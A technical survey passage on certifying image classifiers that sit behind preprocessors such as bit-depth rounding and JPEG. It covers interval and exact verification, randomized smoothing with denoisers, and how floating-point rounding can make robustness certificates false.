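The pipeline can also be certified without the list, using less computation. Rounding is monotone: a larger input never gives a smaller output. So if a value can lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, its rounded version must lie between h(x − ε) and h(x + ε). Evaluating h at these two endpoints for each value therefore gives a box that contains everything the network f could receive. A neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about all inputs in such a box, can then check whether f gives the same label throughout. If it proves this, the pipeline is certified.

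With 3-bit rounding and a budget of 0.02, a pixel value of 0.15 can range from 0.13 to 0.17. Both ends round to 1/7, so the rounded value cannot change. A value of 0.20 can range from 0.18 to 0.22, which round to 1/7 and 2/7, so the verifier has to allow for everything between those levels.

Most verifiers use linear relaxation, which Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. As in CROWN, the verifier encloses each ReLU that might switch within the box between two straight lines, and passes these bounds through the network to get a lower bound on the margin. If a ReLU's input u ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is ¾(u + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at u = 0, where the true output is 0. If the bound on the margin is negative, the verifier splits the problem, for instance into the cases where one unit is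 on and where it is off, and computes a new bound for each case.

The box contains values that h never outputs, so even a perfect verifier can fail to certify a robust pipeline. For example, with 1-bit rounding and a budget of 0.1, a pixel at 0.45 can reach the network only as 0 or 1. If the network's margin on input z is 1 − 6z + 6z², the margin is 1 at both values, so the pipeline is robust. But the box runs from 0 to 1, and the margin at 0.5 is −0.5. The verifier therefore correctly reports that f is not robust on the box, and the pipeline goes uncertified. Checking the two levels separately would fix this, but it partly returns to listing the possible outputs of h.

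The box is a little looser for other preprocessors. Each position in a thermometer encoding is monotone in the pixel value, so the method applies, but the box allows position 7 to be on while position 6 is off, which no real pixel produces. For a codebook of colours, the box around the reachable codewords also contains mixtures of their red, green and blue values that are not in the codebook.

Fine rounding, by contrast, does not weaken a certificate in the l∞ norm. If x₀ is an ordinary 8-bit image and the budget is a whole number of grey levels, rounding to the nearest grey level maps the l∞ box around x₀ into itself, so any certificate for f on that box also covers the pipeline. In the l2 norm, the crude argument for the same preprocessor added 1.52 to the distance, so it could certify nothing on ImageNet.

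Coarse rounding changes the shape of the box. The following estimate is not from any of these papers. Suppose h clears the five lowest bits, as in Weng and colleagues' experiment, and the budget is eight grey levels. If grey levels are evenly spread, about 44% of the values can cross one of the seven thresholds and jump 32 levels, while the rest are fixed. For a linear margin with equally strong slopes, only about half of the possible jumps are harmful, so the worst-case loss is about 7 levels per value, compared with 8 without the preprocessor. The attacker can therefore do roughly the same damage, but through fewer and larger changes. Real networks are not linear, and wide intervals make a verifier's straight-line approximations looser.

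Björklund and colleagues certify image classifiers against patch attacks, in which some pixels can take any value and all the others stay fixed. Within the time limit, their method completed three times as many of the harder patch problems as its predecessor. One-bit rounding would produce a similar problem, but with the free pixels scattered across the image.

### The same idea for JPEG

JPEG also consists of linear steps and rounding, so intervals can in principle pass through it. Within an 8 by 8 block, the cosine transform multiplies the 64 pixels by a fixed matrix, and *Compatibility and Timing Attacks for JPEG Steganalysis* (2023) notes that the inverse transform uses the transpose of that matrix. An analyst would bound each coefficient, divide the bounds by the quantization table, round both bounds, multiply by the same table and apply the inverse transform.

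Doing this one step at a time gives a useless result, because interval arithmetic treats the 64 coefficients as independent and lets them all take their worst values at once, even though they come from the same 64 pixels. A direct calculation shows that the cosine transform and its inverse together would widen a range of ±1 grey level to ±49, even with no rounding in between.

A better approach models the two transforms as exact linear layers and treats only the rounding as uncertain. Rounding changes a coefficient by at most half its table entry q, so the decoded block equals the perturbed block plus the inverse transform of 64 unknown errors, each between −q/2 and q/2. Every table entry is 1 at the highest quality setting, according to *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024). The errors can then shift a pixel by at most about 3.5 levels. If every entry is 16,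 the limit rises to about 56 levels.

The verifier can treat many coefficients as constants because no allowed perturbation can push them across a threshold. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains that the table is designed to discard fine detail, so the coefficients for fine patterns tend to have large entries. If such a coefficient is 5 and its entry is 50, a budget of one grey level moves it by at most 8, to 13, which is below the threshold at 25, so it always becomes 0.

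The proof must account for the decoder's second rounding, to whole pixel values, which adds an error of up to half a level per pixel. JPEG software also does not always use the same rounding function, and the file does not record which one the encoder used, as *Compatibility and Timing Attacks* points out. A sound bound must either assume a specific encoder or allow for both outcomes at a tie.

### Exact verification of quantized inputs

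A solver that works with whole numbers can avoid both the long list and the imprecise box. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) include the rounding of the input in the system they verify. They compute the lowest and highest level each input value can reach, and give the solver one yes-or-no variable for each step between those levels. Extra constraints force these variables to switch on in a fixed order, so each level has exactly one representation. For adversarially trained networks, Jia and Rinard recommend a rounding step size of 2ε, which leaves each value at most two reachable levels, except in exact ties.

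In a binarized network, the rest of the computation is also discrete. Every weight is −1 or 1 (or 0, if training removes it), and every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. Whether an adversarial example exists can therefore be written as a logical formula, and a satisfiability solver either finds an example or proves that none exists.

On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Chen and colleagues could certify 4.31% of images by enumeration. Jia and Rinard verified 77.59% for a different, binarized network, averaging 0.12 seconds per image with no timeouts. An exact verifier for an ordinary network of the same architecture averaged 204 seconds and timed out on 24.1% of images. Going by its layer sizes, the larger binarized network for CIFAR-10 has about 2.5 million weights, most of which training sets to zero. This approach reduces accuracy, however. At a budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network classified only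 35.00% of clean images correctly, and 22.55% were verified as robust.

Exact results also show how much an attack can miss when it relies on a surrogate gradient. A binarized network contains hard thresholds, so gradient attacks on it need a surrogate, as in BPDA. With one common surrogate, an attack left a CIFAR-10 network at 22.79% accuracy, while the exact figure was 11.13%. The attack missed an adversarial example within the budget for about half of the images that survived it. Choosing the surrogate that made the attack strongest at each stage of training narrowed the gap, with 24.69% accuracy under attack and an exact figure of 20.08%.

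Exact verification can take a lot of computation in the worst case. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder than the NP-complete problem for ordinary ReLU networks. That result applies to networks whose internal arithmetic is quantized. If only the input is rounded, existing mixed-integer methods for ReLU networks need one additional integer variable per input value. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines versions of the problem in which inputs must be finite-width numbers and conditions on them can refer to individual bits. Such a condition could describe colour reduction exactly by requiring the five lowest bits to be zero.

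General-purpose verifiers have begun to support the necessary operations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists PyRAT, which finished third and handles the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. Since rounding x to the nearest whole number is the same as taking the floor of x + 0.5, a user could write bit-depth reduction as the first layer of the network and submit the entire pipeline to the verifier. The competition also includes three traffic-sign classifiers with binarizing layers, which have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and take images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Their hard thresholds are inside the network, and none of the benchmarks the paper describes puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary classifier.

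Their results on ordinary classifiers indicate what the interval method could achieve today. The best CIFAR-10 network in one benchmark had 83.54% accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255. At 8/255, the same network design gave the best figures, 57.19% and 35.49%. By the argument above, these certificates also hold if the system first rounds its input to 8 bits. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and takes ImageNet images, but it has only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel. Even for the CIFAR-10 networks, up to 14% of the problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

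Sometimes a proof about h alone is enough. If an attacker cannot change any pixel's codeword, the network receives the same image and the prediction cannot change, for any f. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) proves something similar about the step that shrinks images before deployed vision-language models process them. It constructs pairs of different images that become identical after resizing, so no model behind that step can tell them apart. The construction succeeded in all 24 attempts on four systems that shrink images by a whole-number factor in fixed-point arithmetic.

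Such blindness is sometimes undesirable, because the two images can differ by a mark that a person could read. It is hard to produce in ordinary photographs. None of the 200 natural images tested had a size that the system would shrink by a whole-number factor, and padding them to a suitable size gave only 13 certified pairs, 5 of them with a legible mark. The method does not yet handle systems that resize in floating-point arithmetic, such as Phi-3.5-Vision.

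## Randomized smoothing: certifying the pipeline as a black box

The certificates for pixel discretization require working out what h can output after a small perturbation. Randomized smoothing only requires running the pipeline f(h(x)) on many noisy copies of the image, so h can be JPEG compression, a codebook or a program whose code is unavailable. But the guarantee is probabilistic, and it applies to a new classifier that returns the pipeline's majority vote over the noisy copies.

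*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) used noise this way to certify an ImageNet network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved a larger radius, the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

### From votes to a radius

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, and run the pipeline on the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the pipeline would return most often if one repeated this forever. If that class has a share of at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns the same class for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

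σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

Nobody can compute the true share for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the pipeline on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
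3. Compute p, a lower confidence bound on the true share, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

With these settings, the certified radius for any image is at most about 0.95, even if the pipeline returns the same class for all 100,000 votes. A class with a true share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 3.81, or about 0.95. The limit is 0.80 with 10,000 votes and 1.09 with a million.

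A few dissenting votes reduce the certified radius much more than a smaller sample does. The radius falls to about 0.57 if 99% of the 100,000 votes agree, and to about 0.21 if 80% agree.

### Why the proof tolerates jumps

The noisy copies of x₀ form a cloud centred on x₀, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud. The winning class has a share p of the original cloud, and the proof gives the smallest share it could have of the shifted cloud.

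In the direction of δ, the new cloud is denser than the old one, and on the opposite side it is thinner. The worst possible pipeline would therefore assign the winning class to the points that the shift thins out most. These are all the points behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, placed so that the old share is exactly p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, confirms that no other arrangement is worse. In this worst case the new share is

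Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof compares the noise distributions centred on two neighbouring inputs, rather than the pipeline's outputs at those inputs, so the pipeline need not be differentiable, Lipschitz or continuous. Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for "any deterministic or random function".

The one-pixel classifier with margin 5.6 − 8z and x₀ = 0.45 illustrates this. With 1-bit rounding in front of it, the prediction holds whenever the noisy pixel stays below 0.5. At σ = 0.25 this happens with probability Φ(0.2), or 57.9%, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. This equals the pipeline's robust radius because a single threshold is the worst case in the proof. Estimating the probability from 100,000 sampled votes lowers the certified radius slightly, to about 0.047. Most pipelines have a more complicated boundary,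 and their certificates can be loose.

The radius also has the same form as the first-order bound. If a class's score is Φ⁻¹ of its share, the score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the pipeline does. Dividing the score by L = 1/σ gives the certificate. CLEVER has to estimate L from samples, but here L is known from the chosen σ, and sampling is needed only to estimate the share.

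That difference makes the sampling sound. A vote share is an average, so a region too small for 100,000 noisy copies to hit can hold only a tiny fraction of the votes, and the confidence bound allows for that fraction. CLEVER depends on a maximum, which a single tiny region can determine.

### The vote is a different classifier

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, but the original pipeline can remain as fragile as before. Suppose a one-pixel pipeline returns class A everywhere except between 0.4505 and 0.4515, and the input is x₀ = 0.45. A perturbation just over 0.0005 changes the pipeline's prediction. At σ = 0.25, only about 0.16% of the noisy copies fall in that interval, so the vote has a certified radius of about 0.74. That guarantee does not apply if the deployed system runs the pipeline once per input instead of taking the vote.

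The deployed system must therefore take a vote on every image, and it can only approximate g. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure draws fewer noisy copies and abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may leave the winning class with a true share barely above half, so that the system usually abstains. The certificate rules out a change of class in g, but not an abstention. Each prediction also has up to a 0.1% chance of error at the usual setting, and an attacker who can resubmit an image gets another chance at an error each time.

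### Noise goes in before the preprocessor

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* considers several places to add the noise. Adding it to the image itself makes the analysis trivial, because any change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy images by exactly the same amount. Adding it after some earlier computation also requires a bound on that computation's sensitivity, meaning how far its output can move when the image changes. In either case, everything after the noise can be arbitrary.

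The order of rounding and adding noise matters because rounding has no useful sensitivity bound for small changes. In the one-pixel example, suppose the system first rounds 0.45 to 0 and then adds noise with σ = 0.25. The network f changes class at 0.7, so the predicted class gets Φ(2.8), or 99.7%, of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of 0.7. That radius is correct for changes to the rounded value. But once the original pixel passes 0.5, it rounds to 1 and the vote changes, so the true radius at the input is 0.05. CLEVER with BPDA also gave 0.7 here, for the same reason.

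The earlier bound on the distance between two images after rounding, r + s√d, can sometimes convert such a certificate into one that holds before rounding. Rounding ImageNet images to 256 levels adds at most 1.52 to the distance, so a radius of 2 measured after rounding guarantees a radius of 0.48 before it. With the 3-bit truncation in Weng and colleagues' experiment, s√d is 49, far larger than any radius that smoothing certifies.

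The theorem also requires that no information about the clean image bypass the noise. For example, Feng and colleagues compute a new codebook for every image. This is sound in a smoothed pipeline if each noisy copy gets its own codebook. If the system instead computes one codebook from the clean image and reuses it for all the votes, a perturbation can change the codebook directly, and the theorem no longer applies.

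The theorem also covers random preprocessors, such as the one that deletes random pixels, if they draw independently for each noisy copy, since the confidence bound assumes independent votes. Fixing one draw permanently also works, because h is then deterministic. Drawing once per image and sharing the result among all its votes does not work, because the votes are then dependent.

### Denoisers as preprocessors

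The theorem holds for every pipeline, but the radius is useful only if the pipeline classifies noisy images well. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, and ordinary networks classify such noisy images poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier. For each vote, the system adds Gaussian noise to the input, denoises it and classifies the result. The denoiser only has to remove this added noise, not the adversarial perturbation. A poor denoiser reduces the top class's share of the votes and so shrinks the certified radius, but it cannot make the certificate false.

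At a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. A denoiser trained with other networks, without access to that ResNet-50, reached 31%. Both results were well below the 52% that Salman and colleagues list for a network trained on noisy images. The denoisers that gave the best certificates also left strange artefacts in the images. Their training rewarded them for preserving the classifier's prediction, which does not require a natural-looking picture.

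Salman and colleagues also applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. This is the clearest case of certifying a black box, since the certificate covers any resizing, compression or rounding the service performs after receiving the noisy image. But each vote is a query that costs money, so they used only 100 per image. At σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, even 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of no more than 0.38.

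They describe their method as the first input-transformation defence with a proof. Chen and colleagues had certified pixel discretization on MNIST two years earlier, though no such certified defence existed for ImageNet.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise of many strengths, so the user only has to find the step in its schedule that matches σ and rescale the image. With BEiT, a large pretrained classifier, this method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, with no further training.

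Carlini and colleagues found that one large denoising step worked better than the usual many small ones and took hundreds of times less computation. The usual procedure adds a little fresh noise at every step, and the model fills in details that look realistic but may belong to another class. A more advanced sampler without fresh noise beat the single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the denoiser 35 times for every vote.

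Training on many noise levels also made the model better at denoising each one. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images from a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% accurate on images from one trained on the full range. The diffusion purifiers in the section on BPDA rely on similar models, but the evidence for their robustness comes from attacks rather than certificates.

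### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Even a good denoiser estimates the noise slightly wrong, so the classifier receives images that differ from those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes the denoised images especially hard to classify, and train the classifier on those images. The search uses gradients, but the certificate still depends only on the votes.

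*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) instead makes the noise stronger in some directions than in others. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four l2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, network trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 33% | 14% | – | – |
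| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion denoiser and retrained classifier | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| *Universal Asymmetric Randomization* | 62% | 58% | 50% | 43% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues' 74% is the highest figure here at 0.5, but they tested only 100 images. The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 82%, so the result is not clearly better than Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, which comes from 1,000 images. The lead at 1.0 is larger but still uncertain.

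Each entry in a row of Carlini and colleagues' figures uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single system achieves the whole row. With σ = 0.25, their system certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certified 29.5% at radius 2.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. Anyone deploying the system has to choose one σ before seeing the images it will receive.

A possible remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but because the choice depends on the image before noise is added, a perturbation could change σ and thereby the vote. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, certify that choice, and report the smaller of the two radii. They allot half of the permitted error probability to each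 certificate.

On CIFAR-10, the retrained flexible system certified 45.27% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.65% at radius 2.0. A standard system with σ = 0.25 certified 57.02% and 0%, and one with σ = 1.0 certified 32.17% and 4.89%. The flexible system gave up some certified accuracy at the smaller radius to cover both. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where the flexible system beat an earlier method with variable noise at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 beat both over that range.

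### The cost in computation

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card. Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a much faster card, so 100,000 votes on one small image take about two minutes. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 votes, which took 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with ordinary smoothing and 22.58 seconds with their method. Prediction is much faster than certification, taking Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds with 100 votes.

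*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method with deterministic guarantees, criticizes the computation required and the remaining chance of error. It argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses. It adds that a lower rate would require many more samples, but when the votes are unanimous, cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same radius. Keeping the original 100,000 votes instead would reduce the radius at σ = 0.25 from 0.95 to 0.91.

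Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the votes but weaken the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict how the votes would divide, so certifying a new image takes one pass. It then lowers the predictions using conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from the errors on a set of example images. Conformal calibration usually guarantees only an average over images from the same source as the examples, and an image picked by an adversary may not resemble them. Cohen and colleagues' error probability holds for every image.

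*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses derivatives to approximate how noise spreads through the network. It replaces repeated runs of the network on noisy inputs with samples from a simple distribution over class probabilities, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The confidence interval covers the error from sampling that distribution, but not the error from approximating the network as linear. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.25 the noise in an ImageNet image has an l2 norm of about 97.

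Like CLEVER, the shortcut fails for a pipeline that rounds its input. The derivatives are zero, so the calculated effect of noise on the output is also zero, and the votes appear far more unanimous than they are. Ordinary smoothing would handle the same pipeline correctly.

### Lost accuracy and small l∞ radii

Noise also destroys information that the classifier needs. BEiT alone classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed system correctly classified 82.8% of unperturbed images at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0.

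The guarantee covers perturbations that are small in the l2 norm. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 grey levels in one value, 25 levels in 100 values or 8 levels in 1,000. But changing all d values by r gives an l2 norm of r√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l∞ radius of only R/√d. For ImageNet, an l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to changes of only a third of a grey level per value. Certifying a change of one level in every value takes an l2 radius of 1.52, and four levels takes 6.1.

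With Gaussian noise, a better analysis of the votes cannot close this gap. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation beyond the certified l2 radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its prediction. A larger l∞ radius would require different noise or more knowledge of the pipeline.

The conversion is less severe on small images. For CIFAR-10, two grey levels correspond to an l2 radius of 0.43, and Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at 0.5 after retraining the classifier. The best verified network in the competition benchmark described earlier has a close result, 66.04% at two levels. But eight levels correspond to a radius of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% at 1.75, compared with the verified network's 35.49% at eight levels.

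### Quantization and JPEG under the noise

Since the theorem allows any h, a smoothed pipeline could include colour reduction or JPEG directly. A JPEG encoder usually takes whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the system would have to clip and round each noisy copy first. These steps come after the noise, so they count as part of h and the proof still holds.

The certificate would be valid, but it would probably not be much larger. On the 0–255 scale, 3-bit colour has levels 36 apart, while noise at σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64. Ignoring clipping at black and white, the rounding error raises the overall standard deviation by only about 1%, so the network receives nearly the same image as it would without rounding. JPEG is a weak denoiser. A coefficient with a quantization table entry of 16 keeps almost all of its noise, and only coefficients with much larger entries often round to zero.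 A network trained to denoise can do much better.

*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this design. It smooths networks whose weights and internal values are 8-bit integers, for devices that cannot process fractions. The noise comes from a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution, which produces only values on the input grid. The method ran four to five times faster than ordinary smoothing on processors and phones, with similar accuracy.

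If the image already lies on the grid, adding rounded Gaussian noise is the same as adding the noise and then rounding. For example, rounding 3.7 to 4 and adding it to 100 gives 104, and so does rounding 103.7. The rounding therefore becomes part of h, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies unchanged, at least in exact arithmetic. Lin, Lou and colleagues reject this simpler option because they consider the rounding error too hard to account for, but their discrete version is harder to analyse. Their printed proof treats the noise as equally distributed in every direction, which is only approximately true on a grid.

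*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) deals with rounding on the attacker's side. The attacker changes an image's brightness by raising every pixel value to some power, and the defence randomly varies that power instead of the pixels. Saving the altered image with limited colour depth rounds its pixel values, which introduces small errors that no change of power can reproduce, so the certificate has to account for them separately.

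*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) combines Gaussian noise with a non-differentiable step that cleans up the recording. Its adaptive attacks use BPDA with the identity function as the surrogate and average the gradient over 16 random draws. For a classifier, counting votes over noisy recordings could give a certificate without a surrogate.

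## Rounding in the computer: preprocessing that nobody chose

Even a pipeline without colour reduction or compression rounds numbers, as Goodfellow noted in objecting to CLEVER's estimates. This rounding also affects proved certificates, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which the deployed program does not use.

### How a small change vanishes or doubles

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger in magnitude. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy 8-bit format, whose numbers are 0.25 apart between 4 and 8 and 0.5 apart between 8 and 16. When the computer adds two numbers, it rounds the result to the nearest number in the format, and in a tie it picks the neighbour whose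 last bit is 0.

| y | Exact value of 6.5 + y | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 4.75 | 11.25 | 11 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Raising y from 4.5 to 4.75 does not change the computed sum, but raising it by another 0.25 changes the sum by 0.5. Rounding has turned addition into a step function.

Some results of adding y to 6.5 also become unreachable. The sum is 2 when y = −4.5 and 2.25 when y = −4.25, the next available value. The format contains 2.125, but no y produces it, so anyone who sees 2.125 knows it did not come from adding something to 6.5.

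### A classifier with a false certificate

Randomized smoothing can fail if the base classifier, the one that casts the votes, can tell which number the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for a single pixel. It returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

in floating-point arithmetic, and 0 otherwise. With exact numbers it would always return 1. In the toy format with a = 6.5, the value 2.25 passes the test. For 2.125, the subtraction gives −4.375, which rounds to −4.5, and adding 6.5 back gives 2, so the test fails.

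They ran it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic with a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. Essentially all noisy copies of a passed, and the standard calculation certified a radius of 1.26 around a (1.9 with a tighter confidence bound). But 0 is 0.82 from a, well inside the certified radius, and only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the vote there goes to the other class.

The trick extends to images with a classifier that tests every pixel value against a stored image. At σ = 1, this classifier has a certified radius of about 3.81 at the stored image. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values by one grey level, a perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.09. For every CIFAR-10 test image, the winning class's share of the vote fell to 20% or less.

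They also constructed a classifier that stores 1,000 test images from a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Smoothing certifies all of them at radius 3 with perfect accuracy, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Recognising the stored images requires only linear layers and ReLUs. A dishonest company could attach such a classifier to a normal network and show a regulator excellent certificates on a known test set. However, the construction depends on every calculation using the same precision.

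### Noise clouds that barely overlap

The proof can fail because it assumes that the distributions of noisy copies around two neighbouring images overlap heavily, and in floating-point arithmetic they may hardly overlap at all. The odd base classifier is not the cause, since the smoothing theorem allows any classifier.

The lowest bits of a noisy copy retain information about the clean image despite the noise. For a single pixel value the effect is small. At σ = 1, for any pixel value of at least 5/255, Voráček and Hein could find another value at most two grey levels away that could produce less than 99% of the same noisy copies. But if 1,536 such values are changed this way, half the total in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered image is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. A vote over 100,000 copies of the original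 then contains almost no information about the vote at the altered image.

### Rounding on purpose

The fix is to put a coarse rounding step h before the network f. If h rounds every noisy value to a whole grey level, it erases the telltale low bits, and the smoothing theorem covers the pipeline f(h(x)).

Rounding after an ordinary floating-point addition isn't quite enough, because a tiny error in the sum can still change which value it rounds to. Voráček and Hein estimate that, with errors of about 10⁻⁸ and rounding steps of about 10⁻², this could happen to at least one value in 14% of noisy copies of ImageNet images and 0.3% of noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images. Library routines that generate Gaussian noise also introduce rounding errors.

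Their method therefore draws the rounded noise directly. It calculates the probability of each whole-number noise value to high precision, converts these probabilities to thresholds on a 64-bit scale, and uses a random 64-bit integer to choose a value. Adding whole-number noise to an 8-bit pixel introduces no rounding error. If the random integer lands exactly on a threshold, the procedure counts that vote against the class being certified. The chance that this happens anywhere in 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image is at most about one in 260,000. The only remaining assumption is that the random bits are fair coin tosses, which a pseudorandom generator imitates.

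Lin, Lou and colleagues rejected this simple option for integer-only networks and chose an alternative whose proof Voráček and Hein could not verify. The proof assumes that an inverse distribution function gives a different value for each probability, but for discrete noise that function is flat between jumps.

The repair barely reduces certified accuracy. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, it certified 60.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for ordinary smoothing. Across all noise levels and radii in that comparison, the two methods differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the sound one sometimes certified more images. For the one-pixel classifier above, the certified radius dropped from 1.26 to 0.6, which is less than the distance of 0.82 between the two points.

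| Data and number of votes | Ordinary smoothing | Sound, noise reused | Sound, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

The middle column uses the same noise samples for every image. Each certificate still has its stated error probability, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of samples could make many certificates wrong at once.

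Inputs that do not lie on a grid need an extra step. One can round the input first and subtract the distance moved from the radius. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a grid spacing of 1/1000, this costs at most 0.028. (The paper prints 0.055, twice the value of its own formula.)

### Violations at the edge of the radius

Voráček and Hein designed classifiers to fail, whereas Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for false certificates in models not built for that purpose, along with a few simplified ones. Their attack finds the most direct path to the decision boundary and scales a perturbation in that direction to the certified radius. It then searches many neighbouring floating-point versions of that perturbation for one that changes the prediction without exceeding the radius.

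Measuring the perturbation also involves rounding, so they used two standards. The weaker one requires the norm computed by ordinary software to be within the radius. The stricter one, which they applied only to linear classifiers, requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true norm to be within the radius.

| Certification method | Classifier | Violations, weaker standard | Violations, stricter standard |
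|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Exact formula | 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier | MNIST network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | – |
| Mixed-integer solver | MNIST network with 100 hidden units | 15.83% | – |
| Mixed-integer solver | the same design with only positive hidden weights | 60.76% | – |
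| Randomized smoothing | MNIST network with 100 hidden units | 0.05% to 21.11% | – |

These rates measure how often a violation exists, not how large it is. In one MNIST example, with pixels from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation measured 333.6087764918924. For the neural network verifiers, the attack moved towards the boundary in steps of 0.00001 and tested whether the verifier would certify the distance at which the prediction first changed, so those violations also lie very close to the boundary along the attack's path.

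Jin and colleagues warn that subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a safe remedy. They constructed a linear classifier whose radius was off by about 1,000, which shows that no fixed constant works for every model. The relative error is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, however, because their formula gives that classifier a radius of around 3 × 10¹⁶ with 1,000 inputs.

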